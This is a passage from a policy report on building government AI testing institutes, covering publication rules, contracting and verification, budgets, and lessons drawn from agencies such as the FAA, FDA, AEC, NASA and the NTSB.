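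Gujarat's engineers could recheck a factory by returning ten days later, but a second AI team can repeat a pre-release test only if it can still use the same version of the model, with the same safeguards removed. Access agreements should therefore require companies to keep that version available to testers for several weeks after the first test.

### Rules on publication

Fixed publication rules are the easiest remedy. An institute could commit to publishing a summary of every pre-deployment test within, say, 30 days of the model's launch, whatever the result. The developer would get a short period to correct errors and point out details that might help an attacker, but it could not veto publication. The summary would state how many days the testers had, which safeguards were off and what information the developer refused to provide. If a developer refused the whole test, the institute would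 publish that too.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar division. The full report would go to the company and its overseers, while a short public statement would give the overall result and its limits. This would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide whether a failure is disclosed.

The UK institute could adopt such a rule now, but a developer that disliked it could stop supplying models. The rule would therefore work best if the institute had a legal right of access. The rule should also bind ministers, since governments can withhold findings from the public too, as the halt to the US centre's publications in 2026 showed.

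## Which testing work must government staff do themselves, and what does it cost?

A testing institute can buy much of its work from outside. SpecterOps helped the UK institute build Zero Energy, and the US centre has a chemistry test that a private company wrote. Some American states now want private organisations to run entire tests.

Contracting out testing lets an institute do more of it sooner than hiring would allow. But someone in government still has to recognise a bad test, which takes much the same skill as running tests well.

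| Who does the testing | What they offer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own staff | Access to secrets, no other client, memory of earlier tests | Hard to hire and keep |
| National laboratories | Secure computers and cleared scientists | Their own department's work may come first |
| Contractors | Specialists for a few months at a time | May also work for AI developers |
| Non-profit testers | Skilled staff with no shareholders to please | Need developers for access and donors for money |
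| Licensed private verifiers | Regular checks on many companies | Somebody has to judge the verifiers |
| Experts on call | Extra people in an emergency | Their employers may need them at the same moment |

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator delegates too much of its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

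### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The FAA has to approve every new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, because they know the aircraft best and the FAA has few engineers. Four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

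The FAA used to appoint these delegates individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system it created in 2005, the FAA authorised Boeing as a whole, and Boeing then chose and managed its own delegates with little FAA involvement. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the delegates and the FAA's engineers, partly to cut the number of questions the engineers had to answer.

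The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff for about 1,500 delegates. Only 24 were engineers, or one for every 62 delegates, and only six of those engineers were senior. They also had their own certification work to do.

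### What the FAA missed

The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS, new flight-control software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first designed it for a high-speed manoeuvre, then made it much more aggressive so that it would also work at low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date with these changes. According to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Engineers who knew the details would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls.

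Most aviation regulators delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even heavy delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The US record partly supports this, since US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX, so following the rules more strictly would not have been enough.

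Delegating so much may also have eroded the FAA's own skill. The panel suggested that the engineers reviewing the MAX may have been too little involved to judge whether it complied. A testing institute that hopes to save money by employing a few expert supervisors and contracting out everything else risks the same loss. People learn to judge tests largely by running them, and an AI expert who stops running them will be out of date within a year or two.

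In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates said they had experienced undue pressure. Some raised problems within the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

The FAA's in-house expertise did not help when managers ignored it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a later staff survey, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of staff responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. But three unions had raised similar concerns a month before the MAX's approval, warning that audits after the event were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

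### Taking the work back

After the second crash, the FAA took over the final safety check on each finished 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Boeing had been doing much of this checking, as well as much of the separate job of approving aircraft designs.

Congress passed a certification reform law in 2020 that allows larger fines for pressuring delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had paid only $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. In an action plan, the FAA (2022) said it would once again approve each delegate, assign FAA advisers to delegates and forbid companies to interfere with their work. It also planned to hire at least ten people for a new office in charge of delegation.

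The reforms worked slowly. An FAA-commissioned expert panel found that Boeing's delegates were unclear about their role and feared retaliation (AVweb, *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*). In January 2024, a fuselage panel flew off a 737 MAX in mid-air. That October, more than five years after the second crash, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations for improving the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production. The Office called that oversight "not effective", partly because the FAA did not use data to decide what to inspect (AIN, *DOT IG*, 2024).

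From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks doing the final checks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could do all of the checks again (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing knew about the comparison and had reason to be careful while it lasted. It was still a sensible way to decide whether to trust a delegate, and the FAA could do it only because it had enough inspectors to do the checks itself every other week.

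### Buying a test

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses, published the first test from its partnership with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as 600 questions on "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge that could help make useful or harmful products. The government chose the subject, experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level training checked them. The test appeared about 20 months after the two sides announced their research agreement in February 2025.

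Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models often identified a question as dual-use and still answered it.

An official needs to know a fair amount of chemistry to use those numbers. A model that scores 67 per cent may fail on the steps that make a weapon hard to build, or it may get those right and fail on trivia. The score also doesn't show how much better a beginner does with the model's help. Measuring that would require an experiment in which some beginners use the model and others don't.

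Scale seems to accept this division of labour. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said that Scale could easily build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. This would be useful, but a centre would need staff who understood each field it bought tests for.

Scale AI works for private companies as well as governments, so the US centre should make sure that no developer has seen the questions. A model that has trained on a test can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. To check, the centre's own chemists could write 50 or so new questions of the same kind and compare a model's scores on the two sets.

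### Hiring contractors

There are some able contractors, but not many. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) examined 403 consulting firms that offer machine-learning work, with about 3.3 million employees in total. It estimated from LinkedIn profiles that about 1,100 of these employees could do serious machine-learning research, with a plausible range of roughly 250 to 3,200. The estimate is very rough. An incomplete version of the same method found only nine such researchers at Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 staff.

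The practical trial is more informative. Eight firms spent three days on an AI safety research task, which was to extend existing software with a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Three earned a full recommendation and two a conditional one. They charged between $45 and $350 an hour, although two did the trial for free. The AI agents that took the same trial in 2025 all failed, but today's agents are much better at long software tasks, so an institute might now need fewer contractors for routine programming.

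Schons and colleagues found that even the good firms preferred to have an outside expert, such as a senior safety researcher, decide what the work should achieve. They also found that small firms were often short of staff, while large ones wanted bigger contracts. A testing institute could therefore hire contractors to build software or repeat a known experiment, but it would need its own researchers to decide which experiment was worth doing.

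### Licensing private verifiers

Several states are trying to create a market in independent verification organisations: private bodies, usually with a government licence, that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe the laws passed so far:

- California's agency can approve organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. AI auditors must register with the state by 2029.
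- Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit.
- Illinois's compulsory annual audits, which start in 2028, will cover catastrophic risks.
- Virginia has ordered a study of whether verifiers would be useful.

These laws leave the states with the same problem as the FAA. California's Government Operations Agency will have to decide whether an applicant's methods can detect a dangerous model, and it can't learn that from the applicant's paperwork. Illinois hasn't named a body to approve its auditors. If an auditor reports that a model poses no catastrophic risk, someone working for the state should be able to judge whether the investigation was thorough.

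Annual audits may also come too late. A finding applies only to the version the verifier examined, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that an updated model needs a new review. Developers release new versions several times a year, so an Illinois audit could easily describe a model that most customers have stopped using. Audits will probably be better at checking a company's procedures, which change more slowly.

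Connecticut's incentive is sensible because it gives companies a reason to volunteer. It also makes lenient verifiers more attractive to companies, since a pass is worth money in court. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would go further by protecting verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it would also remove one penalty for careless work. The draft would make the US centre the main licensing body, adding a large job to a centre with a small budget.

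A second opinion from a non-profit tester may be less independent than it looks. Non-profits have less reason to please paying clients, but they too depend on developers for access, and they tend to share the developers' ideas about which dangers matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite critics who fear a "monoculture" in which everybody looks for the same problems.

### Keeping experts on call

An institute can't employ enough people for every possible emergency. LawAI recommends a reserve corps of cleared experts, an idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*. That report also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, which the government would sign in advance and activate only when it needed the work. It describes seven crises that could happen within two to five years, such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure.

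The corps would be fairly cheap. Training 100 reservists for ten eight-hour days at $200 an hour would cost $1.6 million a year. They would need the training because an expert who has never used the institute's tools would spend the first days of a crisis learning them.

The best reservists would often work for AI developers. If an OpenAI model caused the emergency, OpenAI's staff would know the most about it, but they could hardly lead an independent investigation, and the company would want them at their regular jobs. The corps should therefore include many people from universities, security firms and national laboratories. Even then, it could only supplement permanent staff, who would need to know whom to call and what to ask.

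### What has to stay inside

Government staff should choose which risks to test, specify the model version and safeguards, and write the conclusions. An outside firm can build a simulated network or a set of questions, but it shouldn't decide whether the result is alarming. The institute should also keep the records of past tests, or it will have to buy them back from a contractor.

Staff also need to run a good share of the tests themselves, to keep their skills and to check other people's work. Checking alone wouldn't take many people. If outside firms ran 50 tests a year and the institute repeated one in five, the same proportion as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, it would repeat ten. If each repeat took four people four weeks, the total would be 160 person-weeks, or about three and a half full-time jobs. Those people would have to be among the institute's best, and their skills would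 decline if they only repeated other people's tests.

Tests that use secret intelligence or a developer's unreleased model weights need government control for a different reason, which is security. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. National laboratories suit this work because they already have classified computers. An institute that uses those computers still needs its own staff on site and a firm commitment of computer time.

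### What governments pay now

The American figures vary by more than a factor of ten:

| Budget or proposal | Per year | To set up |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2026 | $10 million | – |
| House bill to put the centre into law | $20 million | – |
| Amount its sponsor thinks the centre needs | About $100 million | – |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | $67–155 million | $155–275 million |

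FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre has received $10 million in each of the last three financial years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

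The fourth comes from *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that argues for a much larger centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. The cost works out at roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year per technical staff member. The memo's author was a fellow on a programme for promoting policy ideas, so the figures are an advocate's estimate, not an official costing.

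Britain gave its institute an initial £100 million (about $125 million). The Federation of American Scientists puts the US centre's budget at roughly a tenth of the British institute's, but that exaggerates the gap if the initial sum had to last more than a year. Salaries are a safer basis for comparison. If all of the UK institute's hundred or so technical staff earned its lowest technical salary, their pay and pensions would cost about $9.6 million a year. Many earn far more, so Britain almost certainly spends more on these staff alone than the United States spends on its entire centre.

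### A budget for 100 technical staff

The following budget is for an American institute that tests models itself and has its own secure site.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 people on an average of $180,000, plus 35% for benefits and payroll taxes | $24.3 million |
| Other staff | 35 people on an average of $130,000, plus 35% | $6.1 million |
| Contractors | Ten people, each working 1,800 hours at $200 an hour | $3.6 million |
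| Rented computing power | 512 AI chips at $3 an hour each, running all year | $13.5 million |
| Use of companies' models | 10,000 test runs at $168 each | $1.7 million |
| Running a secure site | 10% of a $155 million set-up cost | $15.5 million |
| Offices, travel and software | 15% of staff costs | $4.6 million |
| **Total** | | **About $69 million** |

Some of these assumptions are based on evidence. The average technical salary is a little below the $197,200 ceiling on the ordinary federal pay scale. The contractors' rate is near the middle of what the consulting firms charged. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. The number of chips is the top of a range cited in the Federation's memo for a cluster that evaluates frontier models. The budget covers renting these chips for less sensitive work, on the assumption that the secure site's set-up cost includes its own chips.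 The remaining figures, including the rental price, are guesses.

The total is close to the bottom of the Federation's range, but it leaves out construction. Spreading a $155 million set-up cost over ten years raises it to about $85 million a year. With the memo's higher set-up estimate of $275 million, running costs also rise, and the total is about $109 million a year. Obernolte's $100 million is therefore reasonable for a centre of this size, though not for a much smaller one.

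The secure site is the most uncertain cost. The memo calls for a site that can withstand attacks by hostile states and whose core computers are disconnected from outside networks. It warns that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough. Nobody has much experience of running such a site, and the cost could easily be double the estimate. An institute that used a national laboratory's site instead would spend about $54 million a year, plus whatever the laboratory charged.

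Higher pay would add less to the total cost than one might expect. Raising the average technical salary to $300,000 would add about $16 million, though Congress would have to allow the raise. Matching Anthropic's average spending per employee would bring the total to about $173 million.

On the same assumptions, the US centre's $10 million would pay for 41 technical staff if spent on nothing else. If the money also had to cover computers, support and security in the same proportions, it would pay for about 14 staff, and the House bill's $20 million would pay for about 29. A centre that small can do good work on a few risks, but it could hardly also license and check a national market of private verifiers.

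If the money arrives gradually, the centre should hire staff before it constructs buildings. The Federation of American Scientists suggests borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the first six months and starting construction after a year. The centre should still begin planning the secure site early because it will take so long to build, and it will need experienced testers to specify the site's requirements.

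## Why have some technical agencies stayed effective for decades while others declined?

Congress can cut an agency's budget and a president can replace its leaders, yet some American agencies have acted independently for decades. In *The forging of bureaucratic autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied the years from 1862 to 1928 to explain why. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won a lot of freedom to start new programmes in that period, while the Interior Department mostly did not.

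Mid-level officials who ran individual bureaus came up with the parcel post, the first national food and drug law and the farm advice service, often while Congress was indifferent or hostile. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012), a law blog's summary of a book on the subject, says they succeeded by building support among groups as different as farmers, academics and businesses. These groups backed the bureaus because they thought them effective, good at analysis and public-spirited.

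*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its "capacities, intentions, history, and mission", held by many different audiences. The number of audiences matters because an agency with several supporters is freer to displease one of them than an agency that depends on a single supporter.

### The drug regulator and thalidomide

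Theories of capture predict that companies will end up controlling their regulators. *Regulating by Repute*, a law review essay, treats Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and power* (2010), as a reason to doubt that this always happens. Thalidomide is central to Carpenter's account.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, thought the safety evidence was poor and sent the application back several times, which restarted the 60-day period each time. After reading in a British medical journal that some patients had suffered nerve damage, she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her.

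In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but there were fewer than 20 known cases in the United States, where the company had only given out tablets for trials. American newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. That October, Congress passed a drug reform that its supporters had struggled for years to pass. It required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said the FDA's reputation is compelling because people believe the agency "has kept them safe".

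Luck played a large part. Kelsey was worried about nerve damage before anyone knew about the birth defects, and a different sedative might have turned out to be harmless. But the FDA benefited from this luck only because it had hired someone who recognised weak evidence and her managers let her insist on better.

The theory has critics. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the 2010 book in Issues in Science and Technology, calls it superb history in many respects but less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. Concern for reputation can also distort decisions. The FDA has a reason to approve drugs too slowly, because harmful drugs it approves make headlines, while patients who die waiting for good ones rarely do. The agency's standing with the public didn't protect its staff in 2025, when the Trump administration announced it would cut about 3,500 of their jobs.

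### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had excellent scientists and powerful supporters in Congress, but its duties conflicted. Congress created it in 1946 to run the nuclear weapons programme, and in 1954 also made it responsible for promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from the hazards. In 1955 one commissioner was already worrying that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history (Walker and Wellock, 2010), concludes that one agency could not do all three jobs.

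By the late 1960s, power companies were building reactors so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the radioactive material and the public. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, and engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work. The Atomic Energy Commission was building a test reactor in Idaho to find out. But it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that it badly wanted to develop.

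In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran small preliminary experiments with a simulated reactor core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real one. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

The model differed a lot from a real reactor, so the result didn't prove that the cooling systems would fail. The AEC's response hurt the agency more than the result did. The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, so it tried to keep the experiments quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. News got out anyway. The AEC then held hearings on its new cooling rules that lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among its own experts. An agency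 can protect its reputation by doing good work or by hiding bad news, and Carpenter's theory doesn't guarantee that an agency that cares about its reputation will choose good work.

The Atomic Energy Commission had already tried to separate its safety staff from its other staff. It gave them their own director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963. The safety staff still answered to commissioners who wanted the nuclear industry to grow and who controlled the research money.

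President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). A second new agency took over nuclear development. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up licensing, so safety was not the only motive.

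### What the split did and didn't change

Four years later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" had survived the split. One of the NRC's own commissioners told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

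The inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident found that NRC inspectors often made no independent evaluation and relied heavily on the companies' own records. In January 1978 an NRC official had pointed out that operators could easily make the kind of mistake that later turned a minor fault at the plant into a disaster, but the NRC did not tell the power companies. The inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside, who could bring in new staff. The government kept the five-member commission but gave its chair more power.

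The NRC has lasted 51 years, compared with 28 for the AEC, but the pressure to promote nuclear power has returned. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes an executive order to refocus the agency on encouraging new nuclear power. In a September 2026 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), senators counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and questioned whether the NRC had properly weighed the combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

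Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has argued that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). A regulator can become faster without becoming careless. But the president dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025, and the others know they could be dismissed too.

*Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the NRC had also lost a net 500 or so staff in the two years to June 2026. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. In July 2024, Congress had given the agency new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. Two years later, it had used only the power to award performance bonuses, giving 18 people a total of $335,000. NRC officials blamed a reorganisation and an unfinished workforce study. Losing experienced reviewers matters more when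 an agency is rewriting so many of its rules at once.

### NASA and the Columbia accident

NASA kept its mission and legal status but lost much of its ability to check its contractors. In the 1960s, private companies built most of the equipment for the moon landings, but NASA's engineers built some early rocket stages themselves and knew enough to challenge the companies' work.

In the 1990s, NASA had to run the space shuttle on a shrinking budget. An advisory committee reported in 1995 that the shuttle had become "mature and reliable" and that NASA could safely reduce its oversight. NASA's standing safety panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". A senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center wrote to President Clinton to warn that NASA was ending the practice of having government and contractor teams check each other. In 1996, NASA handed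 most shuttle operations to a single company, United Space Alliance.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's own staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Contractors' staff for each NASA employee | 7.0 | 9.2 | +32% |

The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

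The inquiry also examined the bolt catchers, which were meant to stop loose bolts from hitting the shuttle when its boosters separated. Every catcher needed an X-ray to check its weld. United Space Alliance bought the catchers and relied on a government contracts agency to verify the X-rays. Both organisations had been approving the X-rays, but neither had a resident specialist who could read the film. When investigators looked at the film, they found that most of it was substandard and showed probable weld defects, though they concluded that the catchers probably hadn't contributed to the accident.

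The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its report to the accident's organisational causes. Warwick, reporting for the aviation news service Flight, wrote that the board found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety. The board wanted an independent engineering authority to control all technical requirements and decide when to waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one member said. NASA set up an independent engineering and safety centre later in 2003, and the shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

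The staff cuts can't fully explain NASA's failures. In 1986, before the cuts, NASA lost the shuttle Challenger after managers overrode engineers' worries about launching in cold weather. Foam had also been falling off the shuttles' external tanks since the earliest flights. A larger staff would have helped only if managers had listened to them.

### Accident investigators and oil inspectors

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 staff and no regulatory power. It investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose decisions the board often had to criticise.

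In 1972 a badly designed cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Canada. Everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA let the manufacturer make voluntary fixes instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same thing happened to another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The following year Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The law requires the department to respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days. The FAA can still refuse them, but it has to explain why.

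Airlines, manufacturers and other bodies have acted on roughly four in five of the US National Transportation Safety Board's 15,000 or so recommendations. That rate doesn't measure how much the recommendations improved safety, and the board may avoid recommending things it knows nobody will do. The board's close work with industry is more relevant to AI than its acceptance rate. It needs information that only manufacturers have, so it lets their engineers help collect evidence after a crash. Its staff then analyse the evidence without them, and the board's members decide on the cause. The board has kept a strong reputation with this arrangement for half a century.

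The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil, was nearly the opposite. The interior secretary created it by administrative order in 1982, and Congress never established it by law. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the same companies for safety. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties wanted the oil and the money. Few people outside the industry followed the agency's inspections.

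The Minerals Management Service's budget reached a low point in 1996, just as oil companies were moving into much deeper water. By 2010 the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 installations in the Gulf of Mexico. Almost half of the inspectors in one survey said they hadn't had enough training. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it.

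On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a spill that lasted 87 days. A presidential inquiry blamed the blowout mostly on bad management by BP and its contractors. It also found that the regulator had come to focus mainly on revenue and lacked the expertise to oversee deepwater drilling. By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the regulator's work among separate bodies for leasing, safety and royalties.

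### The office that Congress stopped funding

The Office of Technology Assessment did its job, which was to give members of Congress independent advice on science and technology. Congress set it up by law in 1972, and by the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. It produced some 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Its governing board had six Democrats and six Republicans, and the office set out options instead of recommending policies.

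In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said that it was slow, since a major report could take two years, and that it duplicated other people's work. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on missile defence. Supporters in the House won a vote to keep it open with less money, but the final budget gave it only enough to shut down, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it.

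The same Congress cut the budget of its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, by about a quarter but kept the agency, and it left the Congressional Research Service largely unharmed. The Research Service answered questions from every member's office, often within days, while the Office of Technology Assessment worked mainly for committee chairs. After the election, those chairs had lost their posts, and dozens of new members had never used the Office of Technology Assessment.

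I find this the most useful comparison among the cases because the three bodies faced the same politicians in the same year. It is imperfect because the office was also the smallest of the three, so closing it was the easiest way to abolish a whole agency without much disruption.

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 to find and buy Covid vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new drugs, became its chair in May and reported to the prime minister. The team combined civil servants with specialists from industry and the armed forces.

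Most experimental vaccines fail, so the taskforce backed several. By the end of 2020 it had arranged access to seven vaccines of four types. On 8 December Britain became the first country to start vaccinating the public with a fully tested Covid vaccine. The taskforce had a single goal, a lot of money and the prime minister's attention, and everybody could see whether it was succeeding.

Critics objected that Bingham's firm invested in the drug industry. But the taskforce only bought vaccines, and a separate regulator decided whether they were safe. This limited the harm the taskforce's enthusiasm could do. The AEC had no such external check.

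Bingham left at the end of 2020, as planned. In 2022 the government divided the taskforce's remaining work between a health agency and an office for the life sciences, and Bingham complained to MPs that much of its expertise had gone. Closing the taskforce was reasonable because the government had bought the vaccines it needed, but it was less sensible to lose the people with that expertise before the next pandemic. When ministers announced an AI taskforce in 2023, the forerunner of the UK institute, they cited the vaccine taskforce as their model.

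### The cases side by side

| Body | Legal basis | Conflicting duties | Skill in-house | Political support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Strong laws, 1938 and 1962 | Few | High | Broad until recently | Lasted; job cuts in 2025 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Laws of 1946 and 1954 | Severe | High | Strong but narrow | Abolished in 1974 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Law of 1974 | Few at first, now growing | High but shrinking | Mixed | Lasted; under pressure |
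| NASA's shuttle programme | NASA's founding law, 1958 | Safety against schedule and cost | Fell sharply in the 1990s | Broad, with tight budgets | Two lost crews |
| NTSB | Independent since 1975 | None | High, with help from companies | Broad | Lasted |
| Minerals Management Service | Administrative order | Severe | Low | Strong for revenue, weak for safety | Broken up, 2010–11 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Law of 1972 | None | High | Narrow | Lost its funding in 1995 |
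| Vaccine Taskforce | None of its own | Few | High, mostly borrowed | Very strong but brief | Succeeded, then dispersed |

The judgements of agencies' skill and support are rough because nobody measured either at the time in a way that allows a fair comparison. Knowing that an agency failed also makes it tempting to rate its skill as low.

### How much eight cases can prove

These agencies are famous because of how they turned out. Investigators look for faults after a disaster and always find some, but nobody investigates an agency that had the same faults and better luck. If ten regulators in the 1990s had conflicting duties and too few inspectors, and only one of them had a catastrophe, studying only catastrophes would make those weaknesses look far more dangerous than they are.

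The political scientist David Lewis found that 62 per cent of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period. Agencies whose founders had insulated them from the president tended to last longer. This suggests that legal design matters, but an agency can survive without doing good work, and Congress may insulate the agencies it already cares about most.

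The FAA's history fits poorly with the idea that a regulator should have only one duty. Until 1996 it was legally required to promote aviation as well as keep it safe, and flying became much safer over those decades. Its failures over the 737 MAX came after Congress had removed the duty to promote. The two duties probably conflicted less in aviation than in nuclear power, because airlines lose customers after a crash. In nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission diverted money from safety research despite complaints from its own safety staff and outside advisers.

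Conflicting duties visibly damaged the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Minerals Management Service, and a similar conflict between safety and schedule damaged NASA. In each case there is evidence of how the damage happened, such as diverted research money or a launch decision. The loss of in-house skill is also a recurring problem, seen at NASA, at the Minerals Management Service and in the certification of the 737 MAX. But skill alone isn't enough, since the AEC's own researchers found a reactor cooling problem and its leaders tried to keep it quiet.

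The evidence that broad support helps agencies last is weaker. The FDA and the NTSB had broad support and lasted, while the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lacked it and closed. But good agencies attract supporters, so support may be partly a result of doing well. The evidence that an agency should serve many users quickly comes mainly from comparing the OTA with the Congressional Research Service. Only the Vaccine Taskforce shows that a temporary body can do excellent work and then leave little behind. DARPA's long record, however, suggests that temporary staff can work well inside a permanent agency.

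Legal status has the most mixed record of protecting agencies. The Office of Technology Assessment had its own law and closed after about 20 years of work, while the Minerals Management Service lasted 28 years without one. The National Transportation Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are both independent by law, but the president dismissed a member of each in 2025.

### What a young testing institute should do

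A testing institute should still be established by its own law, so that a minister can't close it, merge it or change its purpose by announcement alone. The minister would have to ask the legislature or cut the institute's funding, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A budget fixed for several years would make the funding harder to cut. The law is most useful if it also secures things that goodwill can't guarantee, such as access to models and a duty to publish results.

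The institute's only job should be to find out what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. Most governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries, which is legitimate, but another body should pursue that aim. Putting the testers in a separate team under the same leadership is a weak substitute, as the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found in the 1960s. If a single minister has to be responsible for both aims, the institute's head should at least control its test budget and be able to publish without that minister's approval, two powers the AEC's safety staff lacked.

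The bolt catcher example suggests a simple check of an institute's skill. For every test it buys or delegates, the institute should be able to name someone on its staff who could judge whether the raw results are any good. If it can't, it should hire such a person or stop relying on the test.

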